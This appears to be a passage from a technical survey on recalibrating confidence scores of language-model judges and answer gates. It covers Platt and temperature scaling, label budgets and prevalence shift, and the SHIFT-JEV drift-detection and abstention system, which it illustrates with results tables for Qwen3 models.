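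Neither formula changes the order of the scores as long as a is positive, so confident errors stay near the top, as they did after the rescaling in the earlier table of ten answers. A temperature applied to the logits of three or more options, however, can reorder questions slightly. With the temperature used here, a threshold of 0.8 after scaling is the same as 0.94 before it.

Dey and colleagues show how much of the error is out of reach. If a formula τ replaces each score P, the expected squared error is

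L = N + I + E[(τ(P) − q(P))²]

where q(P) is the true accuracy of answers with score P. N is noise that nothing could predict, and I is error that other information could predict but the score doesn't. Recalibration changes only the last term. In their example, every answer scores 0.9, 80% are right, and the other 20% all confuse minutes with hours. Lowering the score to 0.8 makes the ECE zero, but the squared error only falls from 0.17 to 0.16. A check on units would find all the wrong answers, while a gate on the score still can't tell them apart.

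A judge can therefore have a low ECE after recalibration and still be nearly useless. In *IDRAAK* (Ahir, 2026), GPT-4o-mini decided whether pairs of sentences differed in meaning. On 700 pairs from a general language test, Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.452 to 0.013, but the judge was right only 51% of the time and called nearly every pair different. The calibration gain is also doubtful, because Ahir describes no separate test split for these pairs. Another method, isotonic regression, which fits any non-decreasing curve, reached an ECE of 0.000 in all five set-ups, as it would on the data used to fit it.

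### Recalibrating with few labels

These formulas have only one or two parameters, so fitting them takes few labels. *MedJev* (2026) tested a decision model on medical predictions, and Platt scaling with 50 labelled cases cut its ECE for predicting in-hospital deaths from 0.286 to about 0.03. This is one task, and other results suggest that the number of labels needed varies.

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fitted separate corrections for several kinds of question. With 10 labels per kind, temperature scaling reached an average ECE of 0.089, and with 320 it only improved to 0.078. Platt scaling began to do better at 40 labels per kind and reached 0.046 at 320. Given these results, an operator would do well to start with temperature scaling and switch to Platt scaling as labels accumulate.

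A small set of labels works badly when one outcome is rare. In *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026), which studied emotion labels, about 50 random examples were nearly as good as the full set on one dataset. A second dataset needed more because small samples often contained no positive examples, but 25 examples were nearly enough when both outcomes were present. On a third, more labels hardly helped. For a gate, if 4% of kept answers are wrong, a random sample of 50 will contain two errors on average and none 13% of the time. An audit sample of kept answers is therefore poor data for recalibration, and the operator should also label answers that the gate escalated.

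When only the class frequencies have changed, a system can correct its probabilities without new labels by estimating the new frequencies from its own predictions and rescaling. Say complaints rise from 10% to 40% of a bank's messages, and the model gives a message a 0.60 chance of being a complaint. The correction multiplies the odds by six, from 1.5 to 9, which raises the chance to 0.90. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) tests this on Jev. The correction lowered the ECE by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, and had no clear effect on three other datasets. Recalibration with labels from before the change lowered the error much further, mainly because Jev was already miscalibrated without any shift.

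Recalibrating a gate that doesn't need it can reduce accuracy. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) studied a score that estimates whether a video model has seen enough to answer. On an outside benchmark, accuracy was 14% with the old threshold and 87% with one chosen on the new data. But where the frequency of positive cases hadn't changed, correcting the score with the same labels slightly reduced accuracy.

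Dey and colleagues propose a test for deciding whether to adopt a new score. The operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, on each newly labelled question, bets part of it that the new score has a smaller squared error than the old one. If the operator adopts the new score only when the stake reaches 20, the chance of adopting one that is no better is at most 5%. In 47,400 replays, the test adopted a better score 43% of the time, compared with 15% for an older statistical bound. But a smaller squared error did not always lead to better decisions about which answers to review, so the operator still has to check the gate's own error rate.

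### SHIFT-JEV: detecting drift and tightening the threshold

*SHIFT-JEV* combines monitoring with thresholds that depend on the kind of input. Saeed and colleagues tested it mainly on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. When the system estimates that a decision is too risky, it declines to answer, whereas a cascade would escalate.

The risk score comes from a small model trained to predict errors. Its inputs include the entropy, the margin between the top two options, the number of options and the probability the model puts on permitted answers. The system also measures how far each input lies from reference inputs of every known kind. If the nearest kind is close enough, the system applies that kind's threshold. Otherwise it treats the input as unknown and uses the stricter of two thresholds, one set on familiar data and one on two datasets that stand in for unfamiliar data. After a drift alarm, it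 uses this stricter threshold for all inputs.

Saeed and colleagues kept the distance out of the risk score because unfamiliar inputs are not always harder. The system sets its thresholds with a procedure much like that of Jung and colleagues.

Three of the drift detectors show how much detection depends on the signal an operator monitors. Two keep a running total of small changes, one in the model's top probability and the other in the distance from familiar inputs. The third compares how often the model chose each answer in the last 50 decisions with the usual frequencies. The table shows how often each detector raised an alarm for Qwen3-0.6B / Qwen3-4B when all inputs after a certain point came from a shifted source.

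| Detector | New subject | New classes | Changed class frequencies | Altered answer options | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 98% / 97% | 98% / 94% | 0% / 0% | 34% / 8% | 2% / 5% |
| Distance | 97% / 98% | 98% / 98% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% | 6% / 5% |
| Answer frequencies | 97% / 94% | 94% / 98% | 95% / 99% | 70% / 64% | 6% / 10% |

Only the answer frequencies revealed a change in class frequencies. But an alarm doesn't mean that errors have increased. With very unequal classes, the fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B was right more often than on its familiar tasks (89.0% against 78.5%), while Qwen3-4B was right less often (87.4% against 91.4%). An operator would need labelled answers to tell these cases apart.

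The next table compares rules for setting the threshold, with a target of at most 10% errors among the answers given. Each rule was tested 27 times per model, once for each combination of nine shifted datasets and three training runs.

| Rule | Qwen3-0.6B: answered | Wrong among answered | Tests over target | Qwen3-4B: answered | Wrong among answered | Tests over target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
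| Top probability, one threshold | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Trained uncertainty score, one threshold | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 |
| Full *SHIFT-JEV* | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 |
| *SHIFT-JEV* score, strict threshold for all inputs | 32.8% | 5.8% | 3 | 52.7% | 3.8% | 2 |

Most of the improvement on the smaller model came from the trained score. Choosing the threshold by input type made little difference, because the threshold for unfamiliar data was rarely stricter than the one for familiar data. Applying the strict threshold to every input exceeded the target least often, but Saeed and colleagues noticed this only after the experiment and say it needs confirmation.

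Switching to a strict threshold after an alarm helped in some cases. On MMLU questions, where the models made many confident errors, the share of simulated streams over the target fell from 98% to 44% for Qwen3-0.6B, but only from 100% to 84% for Qwen3-4B. No threshold could have made Qwen3-0.6B useful on bank customers' requests or financial news, since 30% to 60% of the answers in its most confident 5% were wrong.

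Separate thresholds for newly learned kinds of input had mixed results in a single training run. Saeed and colleagues updated the models on labelled data from three new datasets and set a threshold for each dataset using 160 labelled answers. On customer requests that included some outside the listed categories, Qwen3-4B then answered 67.0% of questions with a 3.5% error rate, compared with none under the old thresholds. On financial news, Qwen3-0.6B answered about five of 400 questions and got two wrong. Its 11.6% error rate on familiar tasks was also over the target.

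The system needs more labels for stricter targets. With a 5% target, it found no usable threshold in most runs and abstained on all shifted questions. For Qwen3-0.6B, its ECE on shifted data fell from 0.289 to 0.087, but this came from fine-tuning and temperature scaling, which an operator could use without the rest of the system.

The statistical guarantee covers only the kinds of input for which the system has labelled data. The largest model tested had about 4 billion parameters, and many of the shifts were artificial. Saeed and colleagues settled on the design after earlier versions had failed on the same benchmark. The answer-frequency detector needs a fixed list of answers, so an operator whose models write free text would first have to sort the answers into categories.
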